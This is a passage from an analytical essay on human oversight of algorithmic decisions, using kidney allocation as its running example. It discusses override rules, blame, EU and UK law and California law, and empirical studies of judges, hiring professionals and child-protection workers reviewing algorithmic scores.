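People who set the weights or approve the model do their work before anyone knows that Ben will need a kidney. If they notice a mistake like the five-year cap in Britain's liver score, they can correct it for every later patient. But they can't notice that somebody mistyped Ben's blood test. A doctor with his file might spot the wrong result, but she couldn't tell from one file that the formula undervalues young patients.

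The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) concentrates on people who supervise a system while it runs, because they can step in before its output harms anyone. This is a good reason to have somebody check Ben's blood test, but it doesn't justify neglecting the weights, which affect every patient until someone changes them.

The European Union document lists flawed assumptions, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases over to people. A model may produce a confident forecast for a patient unlike anyone in its records, so Ben's doctor needs a way to raise an exception even when the software flags nothing. In American liver allocation, for example, a national board of doctors can raise the priority of a patient whose MELD score understates the danger. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assumes blood transfusions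 are available when it estimates a treatment's risk. Its estimate would be wrong for a patient who refuses transfusions or a clinic that has no blood. They also warn that every patient is different in some way, and that a hospital that adjusted every score would no longer treat similar patients alike.

Conitzer's suggested sample audits are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If auditors check 100 random decisions and the algorithm mishandles 2% of cases, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one mishandled case. If it mishandles one case in 1,000, their chance is below 10%. Rare faults are more likely to be found through exceptions and appeals, if patients know enough to complain. Sarah Meredith, the British liver patient, learned only by accident that a score existed.

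An appeal over who gets a kidney has to come before the operation, so the hospital could show patients on the waiting list their recorded facts and scores and let them dispute a sickness rating months before a kidney arrives.

### One reviewer with too many jobs

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop. The person may correct the algorithm, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for the result, protect the dignity of the people affected or be accountable for what happens. The person may also slow the process down (a friction role) or help people use the system (an interface role), as a clerk does when typing in a customer's answers. A stand-in is there so that the institution can say it has done something about the risks. A "warm body" is there to keep a job in human hands, whether or not the decisions improve.

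Suppose the hospital gives all these jobs to Dana, a transplant doctor who has to approve every kidney before it is unpacked. To correct mistakes, she needs time, information of her own and the power to change the result. To explain the result, she needs to understand how the algorithm reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If she doesn't understand how, she may give Ben plausible reasons that didn't affect his score.

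Some of Dana's jobs conflict. To spot bias, she has to look at figures on hundreds of patients, because it doesn't show in a single patient's file. Protecting Ben's dignity may require sitting down with him, but she may then favour him over Ada, who is in another hospital and whom she never meets. She also has to work slowly to provide friction, yet act quickly if the computer fails at 3 a.m.

Empathy raises a similar problem. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give it as one of three reasons for human oversight, along with correcting errors and holding someone responsible. They describe a teacher who finds out that a failing student has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home, and then extends a deadline or offers another kind of test. The teacher's kindness does little harm to the other students, but if Dana gives Ben the kidney out of sympathy, Ada loses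 it.

Slowing a process down can be valuable when an institution is accusing people rather than helping them. Michigan's MiDAS system flagged people for unemployment fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't reply, it started taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. But requiring staff to read every accusation also limits how many an office can make in a day, which would have reduced the harm even if the staff had judged cases poorly.

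The warm-body role protects the person in the loop, while the other roles mostly serve the people the decision affects. Crootof and colleagues note that keeping doctors employed may be a fine aim, but not if they injure more patients as a result. Professionals often say that the algorithm needs them to correct it when they also want to keep their jobs. Both may be true, but if they stated the second reason openly, patients could ask whether a better algorithm would serve them just as well.

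Dana's employer should therefore divide the work. A committee can set the weights, a statistician can look for bias, and Ben's own doctor can explain the result to him. Doctors who treat neither patient can check the files.

### Taking the blame

If the hospital keeps all the jobs with Dana, she will also be the obvious person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people in her position as moral crumple zones, who take the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system the nearest person protects the technology's reputation.

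Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

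Less than two weeks later, a headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had left out the display the operators needed. A presidential commission described such wider problems but still emphasised the operators' failures. The operators did make serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she objects that the public blamed them for a situation other people had created. Her examples are famous accidents, so they show how this can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

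Crootof and colleagues give a later example from 2017, when the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had allowed steering control to pass between stations without the crew noticing, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

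In the hospital, Dana might have three minutes and a screen that shows "Ada 55, Ben 46". She can't tell that Ada's forecast depends on a quirk in old records. If Ada dies within months, only Dana's signature is on the approval form. The hospital can then say that Dana answers for the mistake. This seems to meet the objection about responsibility, but she is the wrong person to hold responsible because she couldn't have seen the problem.

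Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly be held responsible for a final decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A hospital could apply this test before an accident by recording what Dana saw and how long she had. The people who chose the weights and approved the model should also sign for those decisions, so that an inquiry examines their choices as well as hers.

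### Shortlists and overrides

A hospital might try to give people real control by having the algorithm propose several patients and letting a committee choose. But, as Conitzer points out about shortlists in kidney exchanges, whoever designs the list has already made some of the moral choices. Suppose Ben is competing with five patients exactly like Ada, and the software shows the committee its top five. With 70% of the weight on benefit, each of the five scores 55 and Ben scores 46, so the committee never sees him. If its members would give benefit only half the weight, they would all prefer Ben, but they will choose one of the other five and believe they made the decision themselves.

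A longer shortlist would help a little. It would help more to build the shortlist from several sets of weights, so that it includes whoever ranks highest under each. The committee could also look at a few patients picked at random from further down. This is easy with a few hundred patients, but not with the millions of possible plans in a kidney exchange.

Overrides can undo the consistency that justified using a formula. If Dana often overrides it for patients who have waited a long time and her colleague never does, Ben's chances depend on who is on duty. Conitzer's supermajority rule, under which only a large majority of judges can override the formula, would limit this inconsistency.

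Suppose, for example, the algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are clearly mistaken. The nine members of a panel vote independently. Each member recognises a mistake 70% of the time, but also wrongly flags 30% of the sound decisions.

| Who can override | Mistakes corrected, out of 50 | Sound decisions overturned, out of 950 | Mistakes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
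| One reviewer alone | 35 | 285 | 300 |
| 5 of 9 | 45 | 94 | 99 |
| 6 of 9 | 36 | 24 | 38 |
| 7 of 9 | 23 | 4 | 31 |
| All 9 | 2 | 0 | 48 |

Letting a single reviewer overrule the algorithm produces six times as many mistakes, because the algorithm is right far more often than she is. Requiring seven of the nine panel members to agree before overturning a decision leads to the fewest mistakes, though it leaves 27 of the original ones uncorrected. The best rule depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. If half of its 1,000 decisions were mistaken, a simple majority would leave 99 mistakes and the seven-vote rule 271. Real panel members also share prejudices and information, so their nine votes may be worth much less than nine independent opinions.

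The supermajority rule guards against favouritism, but it also makes the hospital's original weights hard to change. If five of the nine members think the formula undervalues waiting time, they still cannot change it. The hospital could let a simple majority propose new weights for all future patients while still requiring seven votes for an exception in a single case. The panel should decide on exceptions while patients are still waiting, because nobody can assemble nine people in the middle of the night for every kidney.

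### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for decisions that use health data, as kidney allocation does.

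An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely she was to repay her debts. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if an outside agency scored Ada and Ben and the hospital almost always followed the scores, the agency might legally be making the decision. The ruling doesn't specify how often a doctor has to depart from the scores before the scores stop counting as the decision.

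Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to competent people. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, welfare and the courts as high-risk. But an amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's points formula, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

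Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think this duty is badly placed. The supplier has to make Dana aware of the bias, but any over-reliance on the scores will happen at the hospital, where her employer sets her workload. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since proving that someone relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing the right answer. There is no right answer when the dispute is over how much Ben's wait should count. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act doesn't specify how long human oversight has to last.

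Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate a wider range of serious decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and offer human review. The tighter limits still apply to health data and other sensitive information, so a British hospital gains little freedom to automate the allocation of kidneys. The Act counts a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it, so a decision that someone merely signs off is still automated.

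On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that limits how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel files and interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", which leaves employers some room to say that they relied mainly on something else. It also doesn't cover hiring. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

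A reviewer's choice of evidence affects whether they catch the software's mistakes. In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent, and a reviewer finds from the personnel file that the absences were protected leave. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have seen the same absences as the software and confirmed the mistake. The law appears to allow a review based only on the timecards, since the original data can be enough to corroborate a decision.

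Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A hospital there would need to ask whether choosing between Ada and Ben counts as such a judgment.

### Two protocols for one kidney

The hospital could give doctors the final say:

1. A committee publishes the weights, which serve as a starting point.
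2. When a kidney arrives, three doctors who treat neither patient read both files, and each writes down a choice before seeing the scores.
3. They look at the scores, discuss any disagreement, decide by majority and record their reasons.
4. One of them explains the decision to the patient who loses.

Alternatively, people could set the rules and correct them, but leave the individual choice to the formula:

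1. A committee that includes patients sets the weights, tests them on past cases and publishes the results. If two patients are within three points of each other, the hospital draws lots.
2. Patients can see and dispute their recorded facts while they wait. A panel of nine hears requests for exceptions, and seven members have to agree.
3. When a kidney arrives, two doctors check that the data are correct and current. They can stop the process to correct an error, but can't choose a different patient.
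4. The formula allots the kidney, and Ben's doctor explains the points to him.
5. Auditors review a sample of decisions and the results for each group every few months. The committee can then change the weights for future patients.

With half the weight on benefit, Ben starts ahead of Ada by 50 points to 45. Suppose a heart scan from that morning cuts his expected gain from eight years to four. His score falls to 40, and Ada should now get the kidney. Under either protocol, doctors can catch this change because they look at the files before the decision. If a fact has no place in the formula, the three doctors could still take it into account that night, but under the rule-setting protocol somebody would have had to bring it to the panel earlier.

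When doctors have the final say, Ben gets what Susienka thinks he is owed, a decision by people who have considered his case. But three other doctors might have decided differently on the same facts, and Ben can't predict or check how much weight his six years of waiting will get. The doctors also need enough time to assess the forecast, so that they don't end up taking the blame for errors they had no real chance to catch.

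The rule-setting protocol treats Ben like every other patient with the same scores. He can find mistakes in his record before they prevent him from getting a kidney, and he knows which committee is responsible for the weights. He loses the chance that somebody will compare him with Ada and decide that the formula is wrong. Patients with determined doctors will probably also win more exceptions. In Europe, the hospital would need clear legal authority for this protocol, because a court could well treat the selection as a solely automated decision that uses health data.

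The rule-setting protocol seems better for allocating kidneys, provided the panel hears exceptions quickly. Patients compete for the same organ, so each has a strong interest in the others facing the same rules, and they wait long enough for people to correct their records in advance. It makes more sense to leave the final decision to a person when an employee faces dismissal, because there is usually no rival whose claim the employer must judge by the same standard, and a few days' delay does little harm.

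## Does human oversight improve the decisions?

Both of the hospital's protocols rely on people to catch the formula's mistakes, whether three doctors make the choice or a panel only hears requests for exceptions. But reviewers can also overturn sound decisions, as in the example of the nine-member panel, so the hospital needs to know whether they do this more often than they correct mistakes.

### When checking helps

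Suppose an algorithm is wrong in a share e of its cases. Dana, the transplant doctor who reviews its choices, corrects a share c of the mistakes and spoils a share w of the right answers. The new error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w,

which adds the mistakes she misses to the ones she introduces.

If an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but also changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, the error rate rises to 14%. If she changes only 2% of the right answers, it falls to 6.8%. A hospital that counted only the mistakes she caught couldn't tell whether she was helping, because that number is the same in both cases.

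With two possible decisions, Dana reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of her overrides are right. This gets harder as the algorithm improves, because more of the decisions she reviews are already right.

| How often the algorithm is wrong | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong answer than a right one | Right answers she can afford to spoil if she catches half the mistakes |
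|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 2.3 | Under 21% |
| 10% | More than 9 | Under 5.6% |
| 5% | More than 19 | Under 2.6% |
| 1% | More than 99 | Under 0.5% |

A reviewer who overrides good and bad advice equally often helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, though a child-protection office may accept several needless visits to find one child in danger. It also leaves out who is harmed by the mistakes. Suppose an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time in each of two equally large groups of patients. Dana corrects half of the mistakes in both groups, but she also changes right answers to wrong ones, 2% of them in the first group and 10% in the second. The error rates become 6.8% and 14%. The overall error rate barely changes, from 10% to 10.4%, but patients in the second group now face about twice as many mistakes as those in the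 first.

When Dana overrides the formula because she disagrees with its weights, researchers can't calculate an error rate, so most of the research is about forecasts or tasks with known answers.

### People, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

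On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both results can hold if the AI usually performs better than the person, because the combination can then improve on the person's decisions and still be worse than the AI's.

Two tasks from one research project show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the researchers used the same screen layout and participant pool.

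| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The pooled results follow the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, but their analysis doesn't test this directly.

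Showing people an explanation of the AI's advice, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average, so an explanation may not help Dana recognise bad advice. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

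AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy in more tasks than it did then, unless the person knows something the system doesn't. But that is an extrapolation, and the experiments' results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the setups researchers choose to study may not resemble the way organisations use AI. Their analysis covers accuracy and quality of work, so it cannot show whether human involvement made the results fairer.

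### Advice that discriminates

Lawmakers often want a person in the process to prevent discrimination rather than to raise accuracy. The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight does prevent discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

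The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had.

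The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias.

The advice still influenced who got the job or the loan. Without AI advice, professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with AI advice as without it, so both the AI's bias and theirs affected the decisions.

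Accuracy and fairness also conflicted in this experiment. The generic model predicted loan repayment correctly 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. Most participants would have earned more if they had always followed either AI, so a professional who accepted discriminatory advice may have been following the experiment's financial incentives. In later interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

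The participants were choosing, for a few euros, between strangers they saw only on a screen. The professionals thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and less tangible qualities, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so. Still, the experiment counts against the assumption that experienced staff will reject discriminatory advice because they have the power to. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. It recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

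### Judges who overrule the score

A judge deciding on bail has much more at stake than a participant in an online experiment, and usually has more information than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city, and found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

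Some of these overrides only mean that a judge is more lenient or stricter than the people who set the algorithm's cutoff. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers held the number of releases constant. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated least risky. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different cutoff would do as well as the algorithm. As in New York, cases went to judges almost at random. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, the researchers could therefore look at judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

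The judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The best 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They used the algorithm's inputs much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in the results. These differences are only suggestive, since 10% of 62 judges is about six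 people, and the researchers couldn't reliably identify which judges belonged in the skilled group.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges more skilled. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges about to face an election much more often followed advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little.

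A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations change how much blame judges risk. If someone released on the algorithm's advice commits a crime, the judge can point to that advice, but a judge who released them against it may have to take the blame alone.

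But judges didn't all follow the lenient recommendations equally. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, according to an earlier version of Albright's research. The judges treated defendants with the same score differently, much as Dana did in the example with two groups of patients.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that people are generally unable to do what oversight policies require of them. He also thinks such policies do harm by making officials feel safe about adopting flawed algorithms and by weakening the accountability of the vendors and policymakers responsible. The best judges show that oversight can work, so his first conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. His second depends only on officials assuming, without checking, that oversight works,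 and they can do that even in a court with a few very good judges.

### Admissions officers who barely reacted

In a more recent experiment, a score had almost no influence on the professionals who saw it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the university's past admissions decisions, alongside essays, recommendation letters and the rest of the application.

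The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the researchers showed the officers one of the two scores at random. For reasons unrelated to merit, an applicant might therefore get a 7 or a 5 depending on which years of data a programmer had included.

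Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They could rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants with conflicting scores got in, so the true effect could be as much as a quarter of an applicant's chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the difference between the scores.

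Lee and colleagues don't claim that the officers' oversight was effective. The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them while allowing for their imprecision. Either would protect applicants from arbitrary differences between models. But officers who ignored the scores would also have missed any useful information in them, and the experiment has no correct answers against which to judge the admissions decisions. It also can't show whether those decisions were fair, because both models learned from the university's earlier choices and could share a bias that comparing them wouldn't reveal.

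### Child-protection workers

The best evidence for oversight comes from offices that decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a tool that scores how much risk a child faces. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the formula's terms, they were more likely to override bad advice than good, unlike the European professionals.

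Later research on fairness in the same county, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This doesn't prove that the workers chose the right children, since an office could also close the gap by investigating families at random.

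*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to visit. They had resources to investigate about 30% of the reports. For 17 months, the researchers randomly chose which families' scores the team could see. The trial covered 4,681 children.

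The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history with child protection and other services, and workers could have looked up most of that history themselves. It didn't use the new allegation, so a child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse might score low, although the law requires an investigation. The workers received training on such cases and were completely free to disregard the score.

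The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers had used. Among children whose score the team could see, an index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The index result just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance, and the injury result just misses it. In 11% of the cases assigned a score, workers tried to see it but couldn't because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the ones without a score, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

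With a score available, the teams chose better among children with similar scores, but they didn't investigate more families or visit high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment than those passed over without a score. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% when the team had no score. The teams also wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings and recent changes when they had a score, which suggests why they chose better. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases.

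The effects on fairness are less certain. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, between girls and boys, and between ethnic groups seemed to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant result, but it came from a problem in the statistical software. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with low predicted risk than other children with low predicted risk, while the rates were similar when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had little more than 20 children.

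The trial randomised whether workers had the algorithm's score, and workers made every decision, so it is direct evidence that the advice improved human decisions. It couldn't directly test whether people improved on the algorithm, because the county couldn't legally or practically act on the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have prevented more harm and been fairer than the score alone. This is plausible because the score didn't use the allegation, but it rests on more assumptions than the main result.

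### When AI interviews and people hire

AI can also conduct job interviews while humans decide whom to hire. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

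Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. They were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination by the interviewer, which is evidence about how fairly they felt treated but doesn't show whether equally good men and women were equally likely to get the job. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

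In this experiment, the AI gathered the facts and recruiters judged them. Unlike in Dana's case, the recruiters weren't given a decision to accept or reject, so they had to form their own view. But the company never let the AI hire anyone by itself, so the experiment can't show how much the recruiters' judgment added. The AI might have chosen just as well from the same interviews.

### Kidneys that skip the queue

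Oversight can fail even when people have expert knowledge and a good reason to depart from the ranking. In the United States, a regional non-profit called an organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer each dead donor's kidneys to patients in the order set by the formula. A patient's surgeon may turn a kidney down, and many do if the donor was old or ill. Meanwhile, the kidney deteriorates on ice.

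Staff who fear that a kidney will go to waste can skip ahead in the ranking to a hospital they expect to accept it. This is called out-of-sequence allocation, and federal transplant rules allow for cases where an organ would otherwise go unused. In recent years, more than a quarter of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors were never transplanted. Staff who know which hospitals take difficult kidneys have information that the ranking lacks, just as a good judge may have.

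In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported, in *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, that officials had skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly 20% of transplants from dead donors the year before, about six times the share a few years earlier. The 20% figure covers all organs, not just kidneys. Some organisations had begun sending organs to favoured hospitals, which could then choose among their own patients.

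The newspaper found that skipping patients hadn't reduced the share of organs that went to waste. The practice may still have saved some, because organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which are harder to place. But its defenders can't use the totals as evidence that it did. They would need to compare similar kidneys offered in and out of order.

The *Times* counted more than 1,200 people over five years who died after coming close to the top of the list and being skipped. Some of them might have died anyway, or their surgeons might have refused the organ. The newspaper also found that when officials ignored the list, organs went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates. Patients usually have no way of knowing they were skipped, so they can't appeal.

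Skipping ahead can save organs and still be unfair. Suppose that 100 kidneys are hard to place. If they were offered strictly in order, 70 would reach a patient and 30 would spoil. Skipping ahead would save 10 of those 30.

| Policy | Kidneys rescued | Patients who lose a kidney they would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Skip ahead with all 100 | 10 | Up to 70 |
| Skip ahead with 40, including 24 of the 30 that would spoil | 8 | Up to 16 |

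The first policy rescues slightly more kidneys than the second, but it deprives up to seven patients of their turn for each kidney saved, compared with up to two under the second. Much depends on how well staff can tell which kidneys are about to go to waste, and they have little reason to be careful if skipping patients also saves them hours of telephone calls. A federal rule from 2020 adds to the pressure by grading procurement organisations partly on how many organs reach patients, and from 2026 those with the worst grades could lose their certification. A transplant counts towards the grade whether or not the patient was next in line.

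HRSA, which oversees the transplant network, raised the problem with OPTN in 2024 and in February 2025 directed it to write a plan to address out-of-sequence allocation. A plan could let staff skip patients only after a set number of refusals or hours on ice, and require them to record the reason each time. That would replace some of their discretion with a rule that others could test. It would also prevent a few justified exceptions, so some kidneys would be lost.

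### What good overseers have

The clearest difference between success and failure is whether people know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. Colorado's social workers knew about the new allegation, and the best judges paid attention to mental illness and money. The people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were less accurate than the AI and made its results worse. Extra information isn't enough by itself, though, since the less skilled judges had the same reports as the skilled ones but drew worse conclusions from them. A hospital that wants Dana to improve its decisions should therefore decide which facts she may use, such as this morning's heart scan, and check whether decisions based on them turn out better.

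Dana also needs to find out when she was wrong. The European professionals asked for this feedback, but few institutions provide it. It is hard to provide for kidney decisions because Dana never learns how Ada would have done with a kidney that went to Ben. The hospital can still compare doctors who review similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges, and measure how overrides affect each group of patients. But an average of all overrides could mislead the hospital by hiding a few very good reviewers among many poor ones.

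The evidence about time is weaker, because none of these studies randomly gave some reviewers more of it. The bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. In Colorado, the score helped most in the longest quarter of discussions, which lasted 15 minutes or more. But those discussions were also about difficult cases, so the extra time may not explain why the score helped more. The score probably helped the team use the time better by giving them a summary of the past. If the tool had only shown whom to investigate, the team might have stopped discussing the case.

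Overseers must be able to refuse the algorithm's advice without being punished. The Allegheny workers sometimes rejected wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's permission, but a reviewer who fears blame may let a bad recommendation stand. Overseers can also have too much freedom. The organ officials could ignore the ranking easily and often, and the patients they skipped had no say and usually didn't know. If Dana can override the formula on her own, someone with no stake in her patients should read her reasons and compare the results with what the formula would have done.
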